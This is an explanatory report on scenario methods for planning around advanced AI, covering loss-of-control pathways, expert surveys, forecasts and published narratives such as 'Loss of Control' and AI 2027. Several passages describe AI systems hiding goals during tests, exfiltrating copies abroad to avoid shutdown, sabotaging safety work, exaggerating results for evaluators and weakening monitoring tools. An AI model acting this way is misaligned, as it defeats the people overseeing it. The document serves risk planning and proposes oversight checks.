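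When climate researchers score how income affects energy use, they can consult decades of data. Nobody has comparable data on how automated research affects the chance of a treaty, so one expert may score that effect +2 and another −1. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (2026), which extends the method to sudden changes, describes its approach as "structured expert judgement stepped through time on a thin cross-impact scaffold", and for AI that scaffold is even thinner. The unit could at least copy one of the paper's tests by randomly perturbing the scores and seeing which combinations survive.

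Some of the Centre's assumptions also fit cross-impact balances poorly. The method adds up the effects of one driver on another, but the second exclusion rule involves three parameters at once. A team could add a driver that represents a particular pair of values, though the table soon becomes hard to follow.

A more serious problem is that the method favours stable futures. Schweizer interprets the panel's less consistent scenarios as unstable or transitional. That makes it reasonable to doubt them as descriptions of a whole century, but the unit is preparing for six years. Suppose one company automates its research in 2029, and a rival state needs 18 months to start its own programme in response. Automation without a race would fail the consistency test in the small example, yet those 18 months might be the best chance anyone gets to negotiate an agreement.

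Deleting inconsistent combinations can also understate a danger, as Salo and colleagues argue. A combination can fail the consistency test by one point, on a scale that experts applied intuitively, and still describe a disaster. The unit would do better to use the scores to find consistent combinations missing from its set, and to ask how long each inconsistent one could last and what people could do in that time.

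## Building scenarios of loss of control

The unit left loss of control out of its four drivers because it is an outcome that several combinations of them might lead to. It is harder to write into a scenario than an oil shock, partly because it has no full precedent. Convergence Analysis points out that there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to count how often humanity survived. In one tournament, specialists and forecasters with strong records debated such risks for months, but their estimates of the danger from AI did not converge.

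The AI system may also act strategically, for example by behaving well only while people are testing it. A long period without incidents is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a dam, since a river doesn't behave differently when engineers are measuring it.

Loss of control can also happen without any single event that marks it, and it may be irreversible. Planners normally learn from one failure and prepare better for the next, but here they might not get another chance. A useful scenario has to show when people could last have prevented it, which may be years before anyone is harmed.

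### Three routes

In the best-known account, loss of control is a sudden takeover. Training gives an AI system goals that its developers did not intend, the system hides them, and it seizes power once it is strong enough to succeed. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised this account. The system does not have to be malicious. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) gives the example of a system that manages electricity for two towns and diverts power from a third because this serves its objective. The paper also cites an OpenAI experiment in which AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned, without instructions, to hoard objects that the other team could have used.

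Taking over a country would require much more of an AI system than hoarding blocks in a game. The system would have to acquire a lasting goal, conceal it from its developers and from any other AI systems checking it, and gain enough control of the physical world before anyone reacted. Failure at any of these steps would give people a warning. But developers run many copies of many systems, and one success might be enough. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers for their unstated assumptions, describe the idea that AI could escape human control as still highly contested.

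In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes humans gradually losing control of many AI systems. He thinks failure probably wouldn't be a sudden takeover by one malicious system. Machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which is often not quite what they want. For example, a benefits office might train a system to reduce complaints, and the system might do it by making complaints harder to submit. In Clarke's summary of the argument, AI systems spread through law enforcement, manufacturing and company management, and at first most people are much richer.

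Christiano adds a more abrupt danger. Training can favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as competition does in an economy or an ecosystem. These patterns can eventually dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. Because the causes build slowly, a scenario team that sorts its stories into "sudden" and "gradual" may not know where to put this one.

People may notice bad measures and replace them. Auditors and journalists already expose misleading statistics, and developers can train against influence-seeking when they detect it. Detection depends partly on how much attention each system gets. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. He also said that some risk would remain without almost any single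 risk factor he listed. Scenario writers therefore shouldn't assume that removing one cause from the story makes the world safe.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control gradually, without hidden goals in AI systems or any sudden jump in capability. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, firms and states that keep relying on people will lose to those that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits may then care less about their citizens, as some governments funded by oil revenue already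 do.

The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. Attempts to help can also backfire. If the state supports everyone who loses work to AI, they will depend completely on the state instead of on employers, at a time when the state no longer needs them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The account shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and the belief that advanced AI is coming could similarly cause strikes, bans or political upheaval before the technology arrives. Cremer and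 Kemp (2024) criticise much existential risk research for similar technological determinism, the idea that technology drives social change and people merely adapt.

The criticism is fair, but Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They answer that AI could weaken the means of resistance, for instance by helping a state to predict and stop protests. The disagreement is largely about timing, because a general strike is a serious threat only while the economy needs workers. Jedlička's argument isn't entirely reassuring either, because the conflict he expects could itself be dangerous.

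### Supplying the missing causes

Suppose the unit takes one sudden and one gradual pathway through the three schools.

- **Sudden**: in 2029 the leading developer's automated research systems learn to value finishing their projects above obeying instructions. They hide this during tests. In 2031 they copy themselves to servers abroad, and nobody can shut them down.
- **Gradual**: from 2027 hospitals, ministries and firms hand more decisions to AI systems, which are cheaper and usually right. By 2032 the people who knew how to do the work have left, and nobody can take the decisions back.

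In the intuitive logics workshop, the sudden pathway fits "Runaway leader", but that scenario doesn't explain how a misaligned system becomes uncontrollable. The writers have to explain why the tests missed the problem, who gave the systems access to outside networks, and why the owners of the foreign servers didn't turn them off. If they can't explain one of these, they have found either a weakness in the scenario or a safeguard worth protecting.

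In the gradual pathway, by contrast, every step is easy to believe, but the writers have to explain why nobody reversed them. One reason, Kulveit and colleagues suggest, is that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, even before it can replace them. In 2028, a hospital might stop training staff to schedule operations, then discover serious errors in its AI scheduling in 2030 and find that no one can take over. Like the hospital failure that the unit traced by backward logic, this could happen in any of the workshop's four quadrants, so the writers would have to add it as a separate story.

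A simplified chain of causes can leave out the most deceptive version of a scenario. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford to meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues also describe relative disempowerment, which a government watching only for poverty would miss, because people stay well off through investments or a basic income while their say in decisions shrinks.

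### Does an AI system count as an actor?

La Prospective's actor analysis requires the unit to decide whether an AI system is a tool or an actor. If the system does what its developer wants, it is a tool that adds to the developer's power, but if it has goals of its own, it needs its own row in the table of actors.

Suppose the unit adds an objective to its earlier actor table: people should keep the ability to shut down the leading system. All five human actors support it, with a combined power of 9. The AI system has a power of 2.

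| How the unit treats the AI system | Power in favour | Power against | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool of the leading developer | 11 | 0 | +11 |
| An actor that opposes shutdown | 9 | 2 | +7 |
| An actor that also persuades the leading developer and the host state | 4 | 7 | −3 |

Calling the system an actor makes little difference by itself. The balance reverses only if the developer and the host state follow its advice. The unit should therefore find out who relies on the system's advice and whether they have any other source. It can do this without settling whether the system has goals.

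The method still has two serious limits here. Analysts normally infer an actor's aims from its past behaviour, which would mislead them if the system were hiding its aims. Adding up power also treats shutdown as something like a vote, but a system that had already copied itself abroad could keep running even if the actors who wanted to shut it down had more power. The unit could run the table with and without the extra row, and treat any conclusion that depends on the row as unsettled.

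The gradual pathway needs no AI actor, but it needs actors whose power changes. Suppose workers and voters want to limit further use of AI in public decisions, while firms and the finance ministry oppose a limit. In 2027 the workers and voters have a power of 4 against a combined 3. By 2032 firms need fewer workers and have more money, so the balance is 2 against 5. A single table drawn up in 2027 would show the workers and voters winning. This version easily accommodates Jedlička's objection, because workers who organise in 2028 may get their limit while they still have the power to insist on it.

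### When nothing happens on any particular day

Probabilistic methods can represent the sudden pathway as a chain of events. Suppose the unit gives a hidden goal a probability of 0.2, and then estimates a 0.5 chance that tests miss it, a 0.3 chance that the system gains outside access and a 0.5 chance that shutdown fails. Multiplying the four gives a 1.5 per cent chance that the whole chain occurs.

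That calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A system capable enough to deceive its testers may also be good at gaining access and avoiding shutdown. If each of the last three probabilities is 0.8 once a hidden goal exists, the total rises to about 10 per cent. All of these figures are invented, but the sevenfold increase comes entirely from allowing for a system that can plan against the safeguards.

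The gradual pathway may not appear in the calculation. Suppose people make all of an agency's important decisions at the end of 2026, and each year the agency hands AI 15 per cent of those that people still make. At the end of 2032, people make 0.85⁶, or about 38 per cent, of the important decisions. No year contains an unprecedented event, so an analyst listing such events would have nothing to enter.

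The unit could define loss of control as an event by choosing a threshold. If loss of control means people make fewer than half of the decisions, it happens in 2031. If it means fewer than a quarter, it happens in 2035, outside the period the unit is studying. The same steady trend would then give loss of control by 2032 a probability of one or zero, depending on the threshold.

It would be better to use the trend itself, which the probabilistic school is good at, if someone collects the data. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. For governments, they suggest tracking how large a role AI plays in drafting policy and how complex legislation is, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it.

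These measures show how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take it back. The unit also needs to know whether each agency still practises working without AI, and how long it could operate that way.

### What Kilian's experts rated

Kilian and colleagues made an unusually large attempt to map this subject with morphological analysis. They divided the future of advanced AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, competition between states and the kind of technical failure to expect. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. They collected 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on how much it would affect society and security. Respondents included AI researchers, risk analysts and people recruited through AI alignment forums. Those who reported only basic knowledge gave much more scattered ratings than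 the rest.

| Condition | Likelihood (out of 100) | Impact (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, from human level to superintelligence in days or less | 45 | 88 |
| Slow progress | 33 | 20 |
| One laboratory or government programme has the system | 38 | 75 |
| Leading companies in several countries have similar systems | 66 | 56 |
| AI systems seek influence | 65 | 84 |
| Structural harm, as AI gradually takes over decisions | 61 | 58 |

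Respondents considered influence-seeking fairly likely and a fast takeoff less likely, which is closer to Christiano's account than to a sudden takeover by a single system. They rated structural harm as more likely than a fast takeoff but much less serious. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute that it is less serious, because they think a gradual loss of control could be just as permanent as a sudden one.

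Kilian and colleagues turned the results into four scenarios. In "Balancing Act", progress is slow and states look inward, while in "Accelerating Change" technology outpaces institutions and power moves from governments to companies. "Shadow Intelligent Networks" describes many connected systems whose combined behaviour is hard to control. In "Emergence", a fast takeoff happens outside the West during an arms race. They rate this last scenario the least likely and most serious of the four.

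The method for combining the ratings is a weak point. Respondents judged each condition separately, and the score for a pair is the average of the two. An arms race has a likelihood of 67 and strong international governance has 43, so the pair gets 55. The combination therefore looks more likely than strong governance alone, which is impossible if the scores are probabilities. Nobody asked respondents whether the two fit together. An algorithm then grouped pairs with similar scores, but similar scores don't mean the conditions would cause or reinforce one another.

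The counts also don't quite match. Kilian and colleagues report 47 conditions, but their definitions list 46 across the 14 dimensions. Even 47 conditions can form only 1,081 pairs, fewer than the 1,120 they say remained after removing inconsistent pairs. Three extra items on superintelligence in the appendix may explain the difference.

Convergence Analysis makes the broader criticism that the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts. Those forecasts date from 2022, when respondents thought high-level AI was most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years. The ratings are still a useful record of which dangers worried people, and some of those worries have lasted. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts ranked dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponisation as the most severe risks. That survey measured harm in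 ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss and democratic norms. A general loss of human influence is not one of the ten, so the results may understate the gradual route.

### Threat models and theories of victory

Convergence Analysis instead organises the work around threat models and theories of victory. A threat model describes an existential catastrophe and the path that leads to it, while a theory of victory describes a path that avoids one. The organisation's 2024 research agenda, *AI Clarity*, set out to collect both from existing writing, identify the parameters that distinguish them, and test strategies across the resulting scenarios. It prioritised scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within ten years. It also aimed to find intervention points, where action could do most to change the outcome.

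Choosing threat models is difficult. A massive cyberattack would be terrible without threatening humanity's whole future, but planners can't ignore it, because it might leave society less able to handle something worse. It might also make people more careful. A strategy that minimises the risk from AI could still be poor overall if it gives up AI's help against other dangers.

Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful, since it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid many. A theory of victory is close to La Prospective's chosen future. A good one should be plausible, guide action and keep reducing the risk. A constant 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year amounts to about 6 per cent over six years but 63 per cent over a century. The unit could therefore meet its target for 2032 with an arrangement that would eventually fail.

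For the sudden pathway, the unit's theory of victory might be that no AI system gets control of an essential service until outside experts have confirmed its goals. That wouldn't stop the gradual pathway, in which every system might pass the test. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The unit could at least add a second condition, that every essential service can run without AI for a month. Meeting that condition would cost money and slow adoption, so a finance ministry would have good reason to resist it.

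The agenda acknowledges that this kind of work has risks. Detailed scenarios could show developers a faster route to advanced AI or attract investment to it. The unit might publish its account of how control was lost but withhold the technical details of the escape.

### "Take-Off" and "Loss of Control"

Two published narratives describe a similar outcome in quite different ways. "Take-Off" comes from the British set, *AI Scenarios 2030*. "Loss of Control" is one of two endings to a Centre for Future Generations scenario also called "Take-off". *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents that scenario in full, with FrontierAI as the leading American developer and Pantheon as its network of AI systems.

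| | "Take-Off" | "Loss of Control" |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A picture of 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | A story from 2025 to 2032, with an epilogue to 2196 |
| Source of the hidden goals | Accidents of training | Training that rewards finishing tasks and pleasing evaluators |
| Why people don't act | An arms race, and deception by the system | An arms race, pressure on researchers who object, and growing dependence |
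| Main warning signs | A leaked memo about an attempted escape, and incidents that seem isolated | Exaggerated results, suspiciously perfect behaviour, and a whistleblower |
| Last good chance to act | Before the system controls critical services (no date) | Probably before Pantheon's public release in November 2028 |
| Outcome | The system has control of critical services, and severe harm may follow | AI systems seize power in 2032 |

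In "Take-Off", the leading system secretly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. Fixes appear to succeed, and the system's reasoning is too opaque to check. People still sign off on major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. By 2030 they have lost control in most of the ways that matter, although no catastrophe has occurred. The account is believable but hard to use for planning. It gives no dates for the leaked memo or the handover of critical services, so a department can't tell whether it would have had weeks or years to respond.

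Özcan and colleagues supply those steps. In 2026, AI agents begin to exaggerate their experimental results because their evaluators reward good news. In September 2027, a small team at FrontierAI becomes uneasy because the systems behave too well. The lie detectors depend on older models that may be deceptive themselves. Executives dismiss the concern, some researchers who raise it are demoted, and someone runs a smear campaign against a whistleblower. A year later, FrontierAI's chief executive hesitates to release Pantheon to the public, but Pantheon persuades him to do it.

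Acting would probably have been easiest in late 2027, when few organisations depended on the systems yet. After the release, companies that use Pantheon outpace those that don't. By 2030 AI systems run whole organisations, and the people nominally in charge approve what they recommend. The seizure of power comes in early 2032, when drones kill dozens of political and corporate leaders within 24 hours. A unit that waited for the drone attack before treating the situation as a crisis would be at least two years late.

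The AI systems in the story have different goals, many of which conflict, so they negotiate and build a joint successor. An actor table with a single row for "the AI" would leave out this negotiation and any chance that people might exploit the disagreement. The later parts of the story are much less useful to a government, because no ministry can test a policy against a world in which, by 2196, the successor has colonised hundreds of star systems and 220 million people remain in protected zones.

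The other ending, "The Cognitive Revolution", shares the same history until early 2030, so no sign before then could have shown which ending was coming. Here the systems mostly act for human welfare, although some divert resources to mathematical problems that interest them. People are healthy and rich but increasingly feel that they have no control. A government that waited for proof of hidden goals would have waited too long in the first ending, and in this one it would have handed over much of its authority.

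Neither narrative covers the ordinary, gradual route to loss of control very well. The British set comes closer in "Transformation Economy", where AI systems generally do what their operators intend but people override them less and less. Its outlook to 2040 includes a one-sentence warning that even if systems remain secure, people will probably lose influence as they delegate more key decisions. A department that chose its loss-of-control scenario by the lowest security score would pick "Take-Off" and might never read that warning.

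### Choosing warning signs

Milder versions of some of the behaviour in these stories have already occurred. In 2026 developers disclosed cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions, and in a few of these the agents weakened the tools meant to monitor them. These incidents justify closer checks, but they don't show that the agents had hidden goals, because an agent that pursues its task too persistently might do the same thing.

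The most useful signs of the sudden pathway are those that don't depend on the system's reports about itself, such as network traffic records kept by a separate organisation. A clean test result should count for less as systems get better at recognising tests. Analysts should give more weight to repeated attempts to gain access or disable monitoring, even if each one has an innocent explanation, because people in "Take-Off" treat every incident as isolated.

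For the gradual pathway, an agency could record how often its staff overrule AI recommendations. A falling rate may mean that staff have stopped checking the recommendations, or only that the recommendations have improved. The agency can find out which by occasionally inserting a deliberate error, such as a plainly wrong hospital transfer or benefits decision, and seeing whether anyone catches it. If staff approve it, they are no longer supervising the system.

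The unit might plan to stop giving AI systems new powers over public services after a confirmed attempt to disable monitoring, or to restore manual training when reviewers miss more than a fifth of the inserted errors. The one-fifth threshold is arbitrary, but officials can debate it more calmly before the hospital depends on their decision.

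## Writing the story and deciding whether to give probabilities

Once a team has chosen its scenarios, it has to decide how much detail to write and whether to tell readers how probable each story is. Details such as the drone attack and the demoted researchers in "Loss of Control" make the story more convincing but less likely to come true.

### Five likely steps, one unlikely story

Suppose the unit breaks "Runaway leader" into five steps and gives each a probability of 0.8, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

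| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| One company's AI systems take over most of its research | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Its nearest rival falls more than a year behind | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Outside experts cannot confirm what goals the systems pursue | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| The company deploys them anyway | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| No treaty restrains the company by 2032 | 0.8 | 0.33 |

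Each step looks likely, but the whole story has only a one in three chance of happening. Each estimate takes the earlier steps into account, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn in *The Rise of the Futurists* that the more detailed and vivid an AI scenario is, the more likely it will seem. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. People rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone if the two make a familiar kind of story. For example, "the host state rejects the treaty" must be at least as likely as "the host state rejects the treaty after its leading developer threatens to move abroad", because it covers rejection for any reason. But the longer version may sound more likely because it supplies a reason.

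An outcome can be much more probable than any one story that leads to it. If people could lose control of AI in ten different ways, each with a 2 per cent chance, and at most one of them could happen, the total risk would be 20 per cent. The unit shouldn't dismiss a danger because its one story about that danger is improbable.

Each added detail makes a scenario less probable, but a detail is worth including when a decision depends on it. When the rival falls behind affects when the government must act, but the chief executive's temper probably doesn't. Montgomery and Nelson also advise writers to change as little of the present as possible and to avoid "heroic" assumptions about technology and organisations. In 2020, their examples included assuming machine-learning approaches that didn't exist yet. A writer who followed that advice strictly would probably have ruled out AI systems that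 could complete a week's software work by 2026. The advice works better for assumptions about ministries and armies, which still need time to buy and test what they use.

Dramatic stories can also displace ordinary ones. Montgomery and Nelson cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, though such an attack was very unlikely. Kanwisher argued that planning for surprise attacks put weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made an accidental war more likely. A set of AI scenarios in which a rival is always about to win could do similar harm.

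### Five experiments on judgement

Researchers have tested how scenarios affect people's judgement, with mixed results. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan. Participants gave probabilities to broad outcomes, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then to more detailed scenarios that could lead to them. After they considered the detailed scenarios, their probabilities added up to well over one, and their forecasts did not become more accurate. Experts who drew on many theories were normally Tetlock's better forecasters, but they were also better at imagining how each scenario might happen, and they inflated their estimates more than experts who relied on one big idea.

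The unit could easily make the same mistake. An official might put the chance of a binding agreement at 0.2, then give 0.15 to an agreement after an accident, 0.10 to one after a summit, 0.10 to one after a military scare and 0.05 to one through the United Nations. The probabilities of these separate routes add up to 0.40, twice the official's overall estimate. A coherence test like the one for cross-impact estimates would catch this, but only if somebody writes the numbers down.

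Schoemaker (1993) found more encouraging results. He asked MBA students for ranges that they expected to contain various uncertain quantities, before and after they worked with scenarios. The ranges generally widened, which is an improvement because people's ranges are usually too narrow. His explanation was that scenarios use one bias to counter another. Their vivid detail makes neglected futures feel possible, which reduces overconfidence. Scenarios too extreme to be believable could have the opposite effect.

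Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) measured forecast ranges and stated confidence separately. Students who read differing scenarios gave wider ranges, but reading scenarios also made them more confident in their forecasts. After a scenario briefing, a minister could therefore accept that more futures are possible and also be more confident in the one they think most likely.

The other two experiments looked at decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013) gave graduate students a business case and compared scenario planning with conventional planning. Students who used scenarios were less influenced by how the problem was worded and made better decisions by the study's measure. Phadnis and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with practitioners in freight transport, who judged long-term investments before and after considering scenarios. There was no general change in the practitioners' confidence. They thought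 better or worse of an investment depending on how useful it was in the scenario they had just considered, and after several scenarios they tended to prefer more flexible investments.

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, in students and in working experts. But Tetlock and Schoemaker do disagree about whether imagining more futures corrects people's judgement or distorts it. The effect may depend on how much they have already considered a possibility. Reading about a treaty can help someone who has never considered one, but may lead someone who has already thought about it carefully to inflate a reasonable estimate of its probability.

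None of the five experiments compares the three methods with one another, and few studies of any kind do. Derbyshire and colleagues (2023) have called for more experiments in a field that still relies mostly on case studies. The unit could run a small experiment by giving half its readers one story and the other half all four, and asking everyone for the same ranges before and after reading.

### Why three teams give no probabilities

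The British, OECD and Centre for Future Generations teams all decline to say how likely their scenarios are. *AI Scenarios 2030* puts likelihoods outside its scope. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which nobody knows even the range of possible outcomes, and argues that more data or calculation can't resolve such uncertainty. Hobbs and colleagues also cite uncertainty. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than which future was more probable.

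Probabilities would be awkward for the British scenarios in any case. The scenarios aren't mutually exclusive, since the real future could mix them or move from one to another, so a 30 per cent chance of "Take-Off" would mean little without a rule for deciding whether "Take-Off" had happened. They also leave out any UK government intervention so that departments can test policies against them. Any probabilities would therefore assume that the government does not intervene, but readers want to know about a future in which it might.

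The main argument for giving probabilities is that readers will supply their own if the scenarios don't include them. Montgomery and Nelson point out that people who receive several scenarios often anchor on one, and find a scenario plausible if it fits what they already know. Frightening scenarios can also lead people to confuse what is possible with what is probable. One minister may treat "Take-Off" as nearly certain and another may treat it as science fiction, without either having to defend a probability.

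The teams that decline to give probabilities also rely on likelihood more than they admit. GO-Science removed combinations that it found particularly implausible, and the Centre removed an arms race without automated research as unrealistic. Both decisions were judgements of probability, but readers of the finished scenarios see only the results.

Other exercises do include numbers. The appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* has a chapter on drivers and probabilities. Even the Centre for Future Generations wants governments to pair scenario exercises with "specific, quantified projections", and it publishes figures for computing power in each of its own stories. It objects only to assigning a probability to a whole story, which is also the hardest number to justify.

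### The same question in different words

Anyone who does want probabilities must first define the event exactly. In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues show how much this matters for forecasts of human-level AI. Changing how a survey frames its question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The median forecast on the platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 to about 2033 between 2020 and early 2026, but Metaculus's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions. Questions on a forecasting platform must be possible to settle eventually, so they tend to describe narrower events, which will probably happen sooner.

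The review has the same problem. In one place it defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that outperform people at every task, and in another as machines that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. Machines that meet the second definition could arrive years before machines that meet the first.

Some forecasts seem to disagree only because they date different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish the first system with a capability, its widespread use, and its measurable effects on society. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the length of the delay is uncertain.

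Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. They sort forecasters into three camps:

- **Scaling maximalists** expect larger versions of current systems, helped by automated research, to reach human level by the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- **Paradigm shift advocates** think this will take new ideas, and their dates run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later.
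- **Economic sceptics** may expect capable systems soon, but they don't expect the economy to change much before the 2040s.

The sceptics disagree with the other camps about how quickly AI will be adopted, which is a separate question from when human-level AI will arrive. A team would therefore do better to vary the two separately than to write one scenario for each camp. Using two values for each gives four scenarios, including one in which extremely capable systems exist in 2030 but most offices still work as they did before.

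The review also explains why officials make so little use of forecasts. Knowing that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening doesn't help them judge whether a particular policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore want more conditional forecasts, such as how the expected date of an event would change if governments signed a treaty.

### Odds on slow, moderate and rapid progress

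The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, attaches probabilities to three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete complex projects with oversight. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial work faster than people.

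The latest split comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists each group's figure for slow progress.

| Group | Slow | Moderate or rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% | 61% |
| AI experts | 38% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 45% | 55% |
| General public | 41% | 59% |

The economists' 61 per cent is the sum of 47 per cent for moderate progress and 14 per cent for rapid progress. According to Futurism's *Cloudy Forecast*, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. The experts disagreed more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy than about the pace of progress. A scenario team could take this as a reason to add economic effects as a driver.

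These are chances that progress will "most closely match" a scenario, which is a looser condition than everything in it coming true. The Institute learned to be careful about this distinction after its 2025 survey, in which experts gave slow progress a 28 per cent chance and rapid progress 23 per cent. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the survey, complained that the summary left out the "best match" condition, and the Institute agreed to correct the wording.

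*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also points out that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Someone certain that 23 per cent would choose "rapid" and a large majority "moderate" would have answered 23 for "rapid", while believing that rapid progress had almost no chance of being the best match. The rise in the figure for slow progress from 28 to 38 per cent is therefore weak evidence that experts became more cautious, particularly as the two studies surveyed different people.

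Other answers from the Institute's panel moved towards faster progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 slightly higher than they had nine months earlier. Their median year for human-level AI was 2050, under a strict definition that requires it to beat most top professionals at an affordable price. That date is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which they gave an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5), although a reader who sees only the date would assume 50.

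One of the panel's forecasts soon looked too cautious. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert expected the best model's time horizon at 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a time horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

The slow scenario looks out of date too, at least for software. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a working week is much longer than a one-day job, though METR's tasks are tidier than freelance work. This evidence doesn't cover the slow scenario's robots that unload dishwashers. A planner who uses the March figures in December should probably lower the chance of slow progress.

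### When a probability would change the choice

The unit may not need a precise figure. It had three options (overseeing developers, building resilience to misuse, or waiting) and four possible worlds, one of them slow progress. Suppose slow progress has a probability p and the other three worlds share the rest equally. Using the scores in the unit's table, the average results are:

- Oversight: 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p
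- Resilience: 5
- Waiting: 8p + 3.33(1 − p) = 3.33 + 4.67p

Waiting beats oversight only if p is above about 0.47. All four groups in the March study gave slow progress a lower probability than that, though the superforecasters came close. If the unit thinks the closed and unsafe world is as likely as the open and closed-but-safe worlds together, the threshold rises to about 0.56. The scores are invented, and the unit's slow world isn't exactly the Institute's. But the method lets the unit ask experts a much easier question, which is whether slow progress is more or less likely than not.

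Forecasters can also give probabilities for events within a scenario without estimating how likely the scenario itself is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panellists estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert put it at 2 per cent by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Reported losses to cybercrime in 2031 would be $46 billion in the slow case and $70 billion in the rapid one. A finance ministry can use the cybercrime figures to plan for either case. The catastrophe estimates are much less well supported, because there has been no comparable event to check forecasts against.

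The best compromise for most government teams is probably to leave whole stories without a probability, give conditional estimates where they have some evidence, and ask for a scenario's probability when a decision depends on it.

### How AI 2027 was made

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach to the British and OECD sets. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and two colleagues wrote one detailed story, with dates, and supported it with quantitative forecasts of computing power, the arrival of advanced AI and the speed of progress afterwards. A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of systems called Agent-1 to Agent-5, each of which helps develop the next. The story then splits into one ending in which the developers slow down and another in which they keep racing and AI takes over.

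Kokotajlo described the method to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. The team wrote one period at a time, starting with the end of 2024. When it reached the most dramatic parts of 2027, it paused to play war games for ideas. More than 100 people commented on a draft, and Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo estimated that the project took roughly five people working full time for more than half a year.

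The models covered only part of the story. For politics, the team asked people in Washington what they expected and picked a best guess. In an early draft, California passed the AI safety bill SB 1047, but the actual bill later failed. In the published version, Vice President Vance wins the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo told Sun that readers shouldn't put much weight on that.

Kokotajlo prefers concrete forecasts partly because writing them forces the author to notice things. In one war game, players asked their advanced AI systems to build reliable lie detectors, which no one on the team had considered before. The detectors made a treaty easier to verify, because each side could question the other's leaders every day, but they also let a president test officials for loyalty and set off a coup. Dates also make a writer accountable, and they let two people compare their stories and find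 the year in which the stories diverge. Kokotajlo has run sessions in which each participant writes a scenario in three hours, and the group then tapes the results to a wall in order of speed. The unit could run one in an afternoon.

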